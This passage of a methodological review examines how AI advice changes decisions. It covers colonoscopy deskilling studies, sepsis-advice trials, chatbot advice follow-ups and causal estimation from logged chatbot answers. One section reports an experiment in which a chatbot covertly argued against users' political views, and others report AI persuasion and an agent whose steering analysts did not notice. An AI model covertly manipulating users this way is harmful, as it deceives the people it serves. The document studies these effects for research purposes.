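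Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue during shifts. But doctors begin a new shift each day, so this fatigue can't explain why use fell from week to week unless shifts got longer or busier. Loss of interest or disappointment with the tool would explain the decline better, and might also explain why judges in Virginia appeared to use risk scores less over time. If the system had the same effect each time a doctor used it, its intention-to-treat effect would have fallen by more than half within a month.

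### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after using it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after AI became routine. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

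This comparison is meant to measure the skilling effect, but it has no group of doctors who never used AI. Any other change between the two periods, such as in the season or the mix of patients, would count as lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues, who had expected experienced doctors to be less affected, said in comments quoted by The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. But centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next by chance alone.

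Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) raise another objection in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. They suggest the fall may mean that doctors shifted their attention to tasks the AI doesn't do, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. That explanation would be of little help to a patient examined without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

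A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. It recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 examinations.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
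|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Pedersen and colleagues concluded that doctors neither gained nor lost skill. The inexperienced doctors' raw rate looks higher after AI than before, but three of the seven, all of whom had started with low rates, performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Among the other four, the rate rose only slightly, from 37.5% to 38.8%.

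These results conflict less with the Polish ones than they seem to. The Polish study's adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so an odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 fits both studies of experienced doctors. From the Norwegian starting rate, that would be a fall of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points, though the two studies measured slightly different outcomes.

The Norwegian study also lacks a group that never used AI, which matters most for the inexperienced doctors. Their examinations in the last phase came an average of 17 months after those in the first. Doctors in training would normally improve over that time, so an unchanged rate could mean either that AI had no lasting effect or that it held back their progress.

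### Effects on choices the advice does not cover

Advice about one thing can draw attention away from another. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the bowel wall when the AI was on. They worry that doctors who wait for the AI's markings will miss growths it doesn't mark. A trial that counted only the kinds of growth the AI detects well would not record this harm.

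Advice can also push people towards options it doesn't include. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians written cases based on real patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physicians chose a plan that combined fluids with vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). One group saw a single plan recommended by an AI, and every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

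Physicians chose the exact plan in 26.8% of decisions when they saw it recommended, compared with 8.0% of decisions without advice. Many others chose a neighbouring plan, which differed from the recommended one by a single step in either the fluids or the drugs:

| Quality of the AI's advice | Neighbouring plan, without advice | Neighbouring plan, with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
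| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |
| All cases | 33.3% | 33.2% |

When the advice was poor, some physicians apparently moved part of the way towards it and ended up with a better plan than the AI's. An agreement rate would not show this movement, nor would the overall share of neighbouring plans, which did not change. Physicians with the recommendation chose an optimal plan in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it.

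The evidence that the advice improved decisions is weaker. Physicians chose an optimal plan 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rise in neighbouring plans under poor advice was not significant on its own either, but it differed significantly from the fall under good advice. Because there were only six cases, that contrast may also reflect other differences between the cases with good and poor advice.

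The sepsis experiment concerns linked choices for one patient, but advice about one patient can also affect another when they compete for the same resource. Suppose a trial splits 200 patients who need assessment into two equal groups, and intensive care has 40 beds. Without a tool, 20 patients in each group get a bed. If the tool recommends intensive care more often for one group, 26 of those patients might get a bed and only 14 of the others. Comparing the groups would suggest that the tool raises admissions by 12 percentage points, but there would still be 40 admissions if every patient's doctor had it.

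### Spread between colleagues

Colleagues can pass on what they learn from a tool. At Penda, clinical leaders used training sessions to discuss real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert. Clinicians without the tool who heard about these cases could apply the lessons too.

Researchers can avoid much of this by randomising clusters, such as whole clinics, so that everyone who works together has the same access. Wang and Baiocchi recommend this when decision-makers influence each other or compete for resources, but only 11 of the 274 trials they reviewed did it. The main reason for reluctance is probably the loss of precision, which is usually greater than when researchers randomise individual clinicians. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

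1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of patients per cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 16 clinics of 600 patients each and an ICC of only 0.01, the divisor is about 7, and 9,600 patients provide as much information as about 1,400 independent ones.

Randomising whole clinics removes the spillover but doesn't measure it. Raji and Liu point to a two-level design that economists have used to study programmes for jobseekers. Researchers first randomise what share of people in each cluster will get the programme, then randomly choose who gets it. Suppose clinicians make 80% of decisions correctly in clinics without the tool. In clinics where half of them have it, those with the tool get 85% right and those without it get 82%. Comparing the two groups within those clinics gives an effect of 3 points. Comparing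 each group with the clinics that have no tool shows that users gained 5 points and their colleagues gained 2.

Clusters must also not affect one another. Randomising by branch would not ensure this for investors who trade in the same market, because their orders move prices for everyone.

### When nearly everyone already uses AI

Clustering can't supply people who have never used AI, and the global, immediate and skilling effects all need them for comparison. If every clinician has used a tool for months, a hospital group can still withdraw it from randomly chosen sites. It then compares continued use with withdrawal, which measures

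global effect − skilling effect.

In the first example, this is −3 − (−5) = +2 points, because clinicians who keep the tool get 77% of decisions right and those who lose it get 75%. The tool looks beneficial in the trial, although clinicians who never had it get 80% right. Budzyń and his co-authors raise the same concern about trials of AI in colonoscopy. If doctors in the control group have lost skill through earlier use, AI will look more beneficial than it is.

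The 2-point figure is still the right one for a hospital deciding whether to switch the tool off tomorrow, but the −3 applies if the hospital is deciding whether to introduce it to clinicians who have never used it. Researchers could test whether the lost skill returns by withdrawing the tool for longer, as long as clinicians don't use a public chatbot in the meantime.

People who have not yet used a tool may be easiest to find among new trainees, but findings from trainees may not apply to their seniors. In the Norwegian study, AI helped inexperienced doctors find more polyps while it was on but made no significant difference for experienced ones.

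## Following up people who ask chatbots for advice

When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, the company that runs the chatbot usually doesn't learn what they did, whereas a hospital's records show whether a clinician made a referral. Researchers can ask people some weeks later what they did, or read the conversations for signs of a decision, but neither method shows what people would have done without the advice.

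### The UK AI Security Institute's trial

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, paid 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report the results in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, with a different combination of three settings for each group: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether it could see the person's answers and background. The ninth group, the control, talked to it about a hobby.

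Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

| Conversation | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Personal problem, all eight arms | 75.6% |
| Personal problem, chatbot saw personal information | 77.7% |
| Personal problem, chatbot did not see it | 73.6% |
| Hobby | 59.5% |

People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Even among those who described very severe problems, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested.

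### Why 75% is not an advice effect

The 75.6% is a self-reported agreement rate, so it includes people who would have done the same anyway. Long conversations make such matches more likely because they usually contain several suggestions. Suppose a chatbot makes five suggestions, and a person had a 20% chance of acting on each one anyway. If the chances are independent, the probability of acting on at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If people say they followed the advice whenever they did any part of it, about two-thirds would say so even if the chatbot had no influence.

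The difference of 16 percentage points between 75.6% and the hobby group's 59.5% doesn't measure the effect of advice either, because the chatbot also gave the hobby group advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. And the 59.5% is the share who said they had acted on tips about a hobby, so it doesn't show what people with a health problem would have done about it on their own.

The overall rate of 75.6% is higher than the rate for any of the three topics, which was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. The overall and topic rates therefore probably use different denominators, and it isn't clear whom the 75.6% covers.

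The effect of personal information looks more secure because the chatbots that received it were chosen at random. The 4-point rise could still come from either more persuasive advice or advice closer to people's existing plans, which a chatbot can predict better with more information about them. If a chatbot has data showing that a man has been looking at gyms and tells him to join one, he is more likely to report following its advice, even though it didn't change his decision.

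People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This suggests the advice had some real influence, because people are less likely to have already planned a surprising step. But Luettgau and colleagues didn't randomise how surprising the advice was, so people open to new ideas may have received more of the surprising advice.

### The comparison that would supply the missing figure

The missing figure is the share of comparable people who would have taken the same steps without the advice. Researchers could have every participant answer the 16 questions, let the model write a recommendation from the answers, and show it to a random half. The other half's recommendations would stay hidden, as in shadow mode. Weeks later, both groups would mark the actions they had taken on the same list, which would not mention AI. If 75% of those who saw their recommendation had taken the recommended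 step and 62% of the others had, the advice would have raised the rate by 13 percentage points.

This design replaces the conversation with a single written recommendation. Researchers could keep the conversation by having the second group talk to a chatbot that asks questions but suggests nothing. The comparison would then measure the effect of the suggestions, excluding any effect of talking the problem through. In either version, some people in the second group would ask another chatbot for advice, which would shrink the estimated effect.

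Asking people what they plan to do before they see any advice would be cheaper, but people often don't carry out their plans. Suppose 60% of people plan to take a step, but only 40% would take it without advice. If 75% take it after the advice, comparing that figure with their plans gives an effect of 15 percentage points, when the true effect is 35.

*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) describes a trial of household spending that included people who had no conversation with an AI assistant. The researchers surveyed about 4,000 Americans, randomly divided into four groups. One group learned the past rate of inflation, another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assistant generally recommended cutting back, and the advice changed how people's expectations of inflation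 affected their planned and actual spending. Because the researchers asked everyone about spending, they could measure the effect of the advice without judging whether anyone had followed it.

### When people don't notice the influence

Self-reports can also understate influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) had 50 experienced analysts study a dataset with an AI coding agent. The analysts didn't know that a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of four analytical decisions. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, agreement would average 50% whatever the analysts' own preferences, so the advice raised agreement by 36 percentage points.

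When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A survey asking what had shaped their decisions would have missed most of the agent's influence. The AI Security Institute asked about the advice directly, which avoids this problem but makes it easy for participants to say yes. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought was expected.

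### Effects on well-being

The trial's well-being results are easier to interpret, because everyone answered the same questionnaires before the conversation, just after it and at the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues combined the answers into a single score. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had gained 0.09 less on this score than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, which was consistent with no difference. The share of people whose anxiety or depression had become markedly worse was similar across the trial's groups, at roughly 6% to 8%.

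Participants who said they had followed the advice felt better at the follow-up than those who said they hadn't. But the difference was at least as large in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with their problems. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better.

The trial compared AI advice with a pleasant chat about hobbies and had no group without a conversation, which limits the title's claim that following AI advice "does not improve" well-being. Scores in both groups had returned to about where they started, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting effect. Participants were also paid to have a single conversation, and someone who opens a chatbot during a crisis may respond differently.

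### Five days of personalised advice

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One randomly chosen group used a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier sessions, another used one that received a summary of a long survey they had filled in, and a control group used one with no personal information. After each session, participants rated how ready they were to accept and act on the chatbot's suggestions.

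On the first day, both personalised groups gave lower ratings than the control group. The gap was 0.35 times the usual day-to-day variation in one person's answers for the memory group and 0.41 times for the survey group. Ratings then rose in every group, fastest in the survey group, which had closed about half of its gap with the control group by the fifth day.

On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so Akbulut and colleagues' suggestion that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon can't explain the group's ratings that day. A more likely cause, as the researchers themselves note, is the chatbot's instructions on how to personalise its replies, which were the same as those given to the survey group's chatbot.

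The rise over the week is also hard to attribute to growing trust, because the topics changed each day and seem to have come in a fixed order. On the first day, people were asked to draw up a blueprint for a future relationship, which gave them little to act on. On the second, they were asked for one small way to make someone feel valued.

The researchers did observe people taking advice in one task. After the last session, the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions than the control group, by 0.48 on average (standard error 0.22), but no more of the impossible ones. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

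Personalisation therefore seems to have raised advice-taking in the British trial and lowered it at first in this one. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the British trial measured what people said they had done weeks later, while this one measured how they felt about the advice the same day.

### Covert and open persuasion

Experiments on persuasion usually have a comparison group, which follow-up surveys lack. They also show how much the results depend on whether a topic comes up.

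In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

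| Condition | Change in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The covert figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never mentioned the policy. If only a tenth of users mentioned it, and the chatbot affected nobody else, the effect on those users would be 0.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the effect of one open conversation. The small average is good evidence that covert persuasion on one policy has little effect in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that people resist the covert arguments they encounter.

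The chatbot's limited opportunities to argue probably explain the small effect of its covert arguments better than secrecy does. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent does reduce persuasion on British policy issues. If either is right, a chatbot that hides its intent should be at least as persuasive as one that discloses it.

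This matters for advice because people who ask a chatbot whether to leave a job have raised the subject themselves. Their exposure is closer to the open conversation, although they want help and the participants in the experiment were given an argument.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note that changes in attitude can be a poor guide to changes in behaviour, so they measured real donations in the last of their four experiments. Each of 2,888 participants had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, with a chatbot about something unrelated. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

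People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). Everyone faced the same choice and the researchers recorded what each person gave, so they could measure the effect on a decision without relying on anyone's memory. The stakes were low, though, and giving away part of a bonus is easier than giving away money already in the bank.

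About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected no effect of either kind of conversation. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A late follow-up could miss an effect on a decision people made the same day, and an immediate survey could overstate how long a change of opinion lasts.

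### What conversation records can show

Companies that run chatbots also have records of the conversations, and a language model can sort them far faster than people can. In the AI Security Institute's trial, GPT-4o labelled each of the chatbot's messages as advice or not. It also graded how serious the user's problem was, how easily the user could reverse the suggested action, and how long that action would take. A similar classifier could find users who ask about a decision ("Should I tell my manager?") or report one ("I told her this morning").

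These labels describe what people write, which may differ from what they think. GPT-4o's ratings of how serious a problem was correlated only weakly (0.35) with the participants' own ratings. In the Google DeepMind study, the number of personal disclosures counted in the conversations rose faster among users of the chatbot with a memory than in the control group, but the two groups rated their conversations as equally intimate. Both measures may be right, because someone can reveal many small facts without feeling that the conversation is intimate.

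Harmful advice is harder to count when it is rare, because most of a classifier's warnings can be false even if it is accurate. Luettgau and colleagues trained a classifier to catch harmful advice before participants saw it, and it was 96% accurate at telling clearly harmful replies from safe ones. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 96% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 4% of the others will flag 96 harmful messages and 3,996 harmless ones in every 100,000. About 98% of its warnings would be false, so someone has to check the flagged messages. The researchers did this and concluded that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, not counting any the classifier missed.

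The accuracy figure also came from a relatively easy test, which left out the middle of the five-level harm scale. On the full scale, the classifier chose the right level 70% of the time. The professionals whose ratings it learned from often disagreed, and the researchers removed the examples with the most disagreement. A classifier for decisions would face similar borderline cases, such as a user who writes "OK, maybe I'll talk to her".

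Even a perfect classifier can only work with what users choose to report. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 people to confront their manager, and 300 do. If 20% of those 300 return to say so, and 5% of the other 700 return to say they didn't, the records will contain 60 people who acted and 35 who didn't. Judging by those reports, 63% of people followed the advice, but the true figure is 30%.

The question "Should I resign?" also doesn't show whether the user is undecided or wants approval for a decision already made. Sometimes the conversation contains both an initial plan and a revised one, as when a user writes "I'm resigning tomorrow" and later "I'll wait until I have another offer". But as in other before-and-after comparisons, the user might have reconsidered without any advice.

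Linking the records to a follow-up survey would solve part of the problem. The records show exactly what the chatbot recommended to each person, and researchers can use the survey to ask about that action and several that it recommended only to other people. They could then compare how often people took an action when the chatbot had recommended it and when it hadn't. But people who got different advice usually had different problems, since a chatbot sends people with chest pain to a doctor and tells people with a cold to rest. The comparison is fair only when people received different advice by chance.

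## Using the randomness in a chatbot's answers

A chatbot can supply that chance without anyone planning an experiment. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token at random, with probabilities it calculates from the text so far. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different advice for reasons unrelated to who they are.

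Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) use this randomness to estimate effects from ordinary use. For each conversation, the company stores the answer the user saw, at least one answer the user could have seen instead, and the relative probability of the two. They call these records *logged counterfactual exposures*. Each conversation becomes an experiment with one participant, and averaging over many conversations gives an estimate of how people respond to one kind of advice compared with another.

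### Weighting by the probability of the advice

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model about tightness in the chest after exercise. Each person has a 0.7 probability of getting advice from the model to see a doctor and a 0.3 probability of getting advice to wait. Another 1,000 people ask about a mild cough, and their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

| Query | Got "see a doctor" | Later saw a doctor | Got "wait" | Later saw a doctor |
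|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tightness | 700 | 420 (60%) | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Mild cough | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Both | 900 | 460 (51%) | 1,100 | 200 (18%) |

Among people who sent the same query, only chance decided who got which advice. Being told "see a doctor" rather than "wait" therefore raised the share who saw a doctor by 20 percentage points for chest tightness and 10 for a cough, or 15 on average. Pooling the queries gives 33 points, more than twice the true figure, because most people who got "see a doctor" had chest tightness and would have seen doctors more often than people with a cough whatever the chatbot wrote.

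In practice, almost every user words the question differently, so a researcher can rarely compare people who sent the same query, as they could in this example. Weighting avoids this problem because it needs only the probability of the advice each user got. If 70% of people got "see a doctor" and 420 of those people went, dividing 420 by 0.7 gives an estimate of 600 who would have gone if everyone had got that advice.

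| Query | Visits if everyone got "see a doctor" | Visits if everyone got "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Chest tightness | 420 ÷ 0.7 = 600 | 120 ÷ 0.3 = 400 |
| Mild cough | 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 | 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 |
| Both | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 500 of 2,000 (25%) |

The difference is 15 points, as it should be. The calculation doesn't require the user's age, illness or level of anxiety. These may affect how someone words a question and whether they go to a doctor, but they don't affect which answer the model samples for a given query.

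### Comparing pairs of answers

The company doesn't need to know the probabilities if it draws a second answer independently from the same model and stores it without showing it to the user. For chest tightness, the chance that the user sees "see a doctor" while the stored answer is "wait" is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the chance of the reverse is the same. So for any query, when the two answers give different advice, each was equally likely to be the one the user saw.

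In the example, chest tightness provides 210 pairs in each direction and the cough provides 160. Of the 370 people who saw "see a doctor" while the stored answer was "wait", 158 went to a doctor (42.7%). Of the 370 who saw "wait" while the stored answer was "see a doctor", 100 went (27.0%). The difference is 15.7 percentage points, slightly above 15 because the model's advice varies more on chest tightness, so that query provides more of the pairs.

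In the other 63% of conversations, both answers gave the same advice. Athey, Imbens and Ji drop these because they contain no comparison. Counting them as zeros would shrink the estimate to 5.8 points.

Their general formula does use weights, because it covers systems that first pick two candidate answers and then choose between them with unequal probabilities. The weight is one divided by the probability of the answer the user saw. (The text defines *P* as the probability of the answer shown, but the printed formula is right only if *P* is the probability of the answer with the feature.) Applying these weights to pairs drawn independently would correct for the probabilities twice and give 5.4 points. Analysts therefore have to know how the second answer was produced.

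The stored answer also provides a placebo test, because nobody read it and so it can't have changed anyone's decision. Among people who saw "see a doctor", 57% went to one when the stored answer was the same and 43% when it was "wait". That gap can only come from differences between the queries, and those differences are why the pooled comparison fails.

### Resampling when the probabilities are unavailable

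Companies don't always log probabilities, and when a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the visible text is the wrong one to log because it depends on the reasoning that came first. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes the probability of an answer as a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. Suppose a model's hidden reasoning favours recommending a doctor 70% of the time, and the visible advice then follows with probability 0.99. Using the visible text's logged probability would give a weight of 1/0.99, when the right weight is about 1/0.7.

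The company can instead rerun the same query, including the reasoning, and classify each new answer. If it runs the query a fixed number of times and uses the observed share as the probability, the weights will be too large on average. For example, if the true probability is 0.3 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the weight (one divided by the estimate) is 5 or 2.5, which averages 3.75 instead of the correct 3.33.

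Athey, Imbens and Ji avoid this with a stopping rule from the 1940s. The company reruns the query until the kind of advice the user got has come up *r* times. If that takes *T* runs, the weight is *T*/*r*, and its average is exactly one divided by the true probability. With *r* = 5, the company needs about 17 runs for a user whose kind of advice had a probability of 0.3, and an average of 10 across all users. In the chest-tightness example, the extra noise would increase the standard error by about 5%.

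Advice with a probability near zero needs many runs and gets a very large weight, so the researchers recommend leaving out queries where one kind of advice is almost certain. The estimate then applies only to the remaining queries.

The reruns must use the same model, instructions, sampling settings and conversation history as the original. To test this, researchers can take conversations where 70% of reruns produce the advice "see a doctor" and check whether about 70% of the users received it. If 80% did, the system has probably changed since the original conversations.

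### An effect that includes whatever accompanies the advice

This method estimates the average difference in outcomes between answers with a given feature and answers without it, as the model produces them. Athey, Imbens and Ji call this difference a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect. Answers that recommend a doctor may also be longer and mention more frightening diseases. If mentioning those diseases accounts for 5 points of a 15-point difference, the estimate is still 15 points.

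That is the right figure for a company that wants its model to give such answers more often. It would probably be too high for a company that plans to add "see a doctor" to otherwise reassuring answers. Using model versions as an instrument required assuming that versions affect decisions only through the advice. This method doesn't need that assumption, because it measures the effect of the whole answer rather than of the advice alone.

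To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of another feature of the answer, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in the advice but match on that feature. If every answer that recommends a doctor also mentions a frightening disease, no such pairs exist, and researchers can't tell which of the two affected people, however much data they collect.

Athey, Imbens and Ji compare their estimator with the usual alternatives in a mathematical model of a lending site, where an algorithm shows people pitches for loans. It tends to show concrete pitches to people who like them, and those people also lend more. An ordinary regression of lending on concreteness then converges to

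true effect + (effect of the preference on lending × increase in the preference with concreteness).

With a true effect of 10 points, a preference effect of 20 and an increase of 0.5, the regression would give 20. If the site has recorded the preference, controlling for it removes the error. If the algorithm responds to a trait that the researcher can't see, the regression with controls is also wrong, but the comparison within pairs still gives 10. This is good evidence for the method's logic, but the model contains no real users, so it can't show how much usable variation real conversations contain.

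### How often the advice differs

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots the same 150 questions about breathing problems twice, several days apart. The two answers differed enough to change what a patient might do in 6.0% of pairs from ChatGPT-5.5, 10.7% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 15.3% from Grok 4.1. The researchers couldn't see whether the companies had changed the systems between rounds, so chance may account for only part of these differences.

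Harder decisions seem to produce more variation. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* repeated its queries about 107 cancer cases. The recommended treatment differed from the first answer in an average of 12.8% of cases with Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% with GPT-5.2 and 28.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Careful engineering removes much of the variation. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a triage system tied to clinical guidelines gave the correct level of urgency on all ten runs in 47 of 50 scenarios. A comparison system that searched the web changed its answer in 13 of the 50.

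If 6% of pairs are useful, a company needs about 110,000 conversations to detect a 3-point change in a visit rate of about 25%. Those conversations would yield about 6,700 useful pairs, which puts roughly 3,300 people on each side. But the company has to follow up only those 6,700 people, because it can find the useful pairs before it measures any outcomes.

Classification errors also distort the estimated effect more when the advice rarely differs. If a classifier labels 98% of answers correctly and the advice truly differs in 6% of pairs, about two-fifths of the differences it finds would be false, so a true effect of 15 points would be measured as 9.

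Answers can also vary a great deal without providing the comparison a researcher wants. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on symptoms described in Japanese. At a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the sampling is), the share of runs that gave the most common answer averaged between 0.44 and 0.60, compared with between 0.75 and 0.93 at a temperature of 0. Yet for emergencies such as bleeding that wouldn't stop, at least 99.7% of answers at either setting recommended something less urgent than they should have. A researcher could use those answers to study how people respond to "rest" compared with "ask a pharmacist", but would learn hardly anything about how they respond to "call an ambulance".

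A company could raise the temperature to make the answers vary more, but it would then be giving some people worse advice for the sake of the measurement, which raises questions of consent. If the temperature is left alone, the method mostly measures how people respond to advice on borderline questions, much as a leniency design measures effects on the patients doctors disagree about. Advice may affect someone quite differently if their symptoms always produce the same answer.

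### Unseen outcomes and later turns

Random answers help only if someone finds out what users did, and relying on reports that users volunteer can bias even a random comparison. Suppose people with chest tightness report back at the same rates as in the earlier example about confronting a manager: 20% of those who act and 5% of those who don't. Among those who report, 86% of people who got "see a doctor" went, compared with 73% of those who got "wait", so the 20-point effect would look like 13 points.

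Dividing reported visits by the number of people who got each kind of advice gives 12% and 8%. The 4-point difference is a valid estimate of the effect on reported visits, but it understates the effect on actual visits. Surveying everyone in the useful pairs would be better, provided the advice doesn't influence who replies.

The first answer also affects the rest of the conversation. Someone who reads "wait" may reply "are you sure?" and then get "see a doctor". Comparing people by the first answer they got is still fair, but it measures the combined effect of that answer and everything that followed, not the effect of getting "wait" throughout the conversation.

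Researchers can compare answers at a later turn in the same way, holding the earlier conversation fixed. But only some people get that far, and the earlier advice may have influenced who does. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each turn as a separate decision and does not claim an unbiased estimate of the value of a whole course of coaching.

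Even with complete outcomes, the method only compares one answer with another, not with getting no advice. Either answer could cause the difference, as with the ticked and unticked boxes on Virginia's sentencing worksheets. "See a doctor" may have persuaded some people to go, or "wait" may have kept some at home. If the model sometimes gives information without a recommendation, that answer is a more neutral comparison, but its users have still consulted a chatbot.

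### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation also uses the randomness in old logs, but for a different estimand. It estimates the average outcome if a different model, or *policy*, had answered the same users. Suppose a new model would say "see a doctor" to 90% of people with chest tightness instead of 70%. Each old outcome gets a weight equal to the new model's probability of that advice divided by the old model's:

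(420 × 0.9/0.7 + 120 × 0.1/0.3) ÷ 1,000 = 58%.

Visits would rise from 54% to 58%, assuming the two models' answers differ only in how often they give each kind of advice. A company choosing between models needs this figure, which it can't get from pairs of the old model's answers alone.

Standard off-policy evaluation doesn't make that assumption, so it weights each answer by the probability of its entire text under the new model relative to the old one. This rarely works for long answers. If the new model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% lower than the old model did, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A few answers that are much more likely under the new model than the old one then dominate the average.

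Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried this reweighting on 4,961 prompts, with quality scores from an AI judge as the outcome. For models or instructions that differed from the original, the weighted data held only as much information as an equally weighted sample less than 1% of its size. The figure was 26% even for an identical copy of the original model, where it should have been close to 100%, which suggests that the recorded probabilities were unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised the figure above 80%, but the estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of models correctly, no better than chance. Reweighting can't supply answers missing from the logs, and the original model had seldom written the kind of answer that the others typically wrote.

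Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating new answers and scoring those instead. This works for quality because a judge can score any text, but it can't measure effects on decisions, since no user has read the new answers and acted on them.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids using text probabilities by giving more weight to old answers whose meaning is close to the new model's answers. Applying this method to decisions would require a measure of meaning that reliably separates "see a doctor" from "you don't need to see a doctor", even though they share most of their words.

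If users choose their own model, the logs lack even the random assignment that off-policy evaluation starts from. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) points out that the same characteristics can affect both which model people pick and how they judge its answers. Someone worried about their health might choose the more expensive model and also be quicker to see a doctor. Comparing two answers from the chosen model avoids this problem, because the same person could have received either.

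## How an AI lab could run these measurements

An AI lab can choose which users get which version of its advice, which few outside researchers can do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports that online platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year. But these experiments mostly measure what people do inside the product, such as how often they return. To measure how advice changes decisions, a lab also needs to know what people decided, and they usually make those decisions outside the product.

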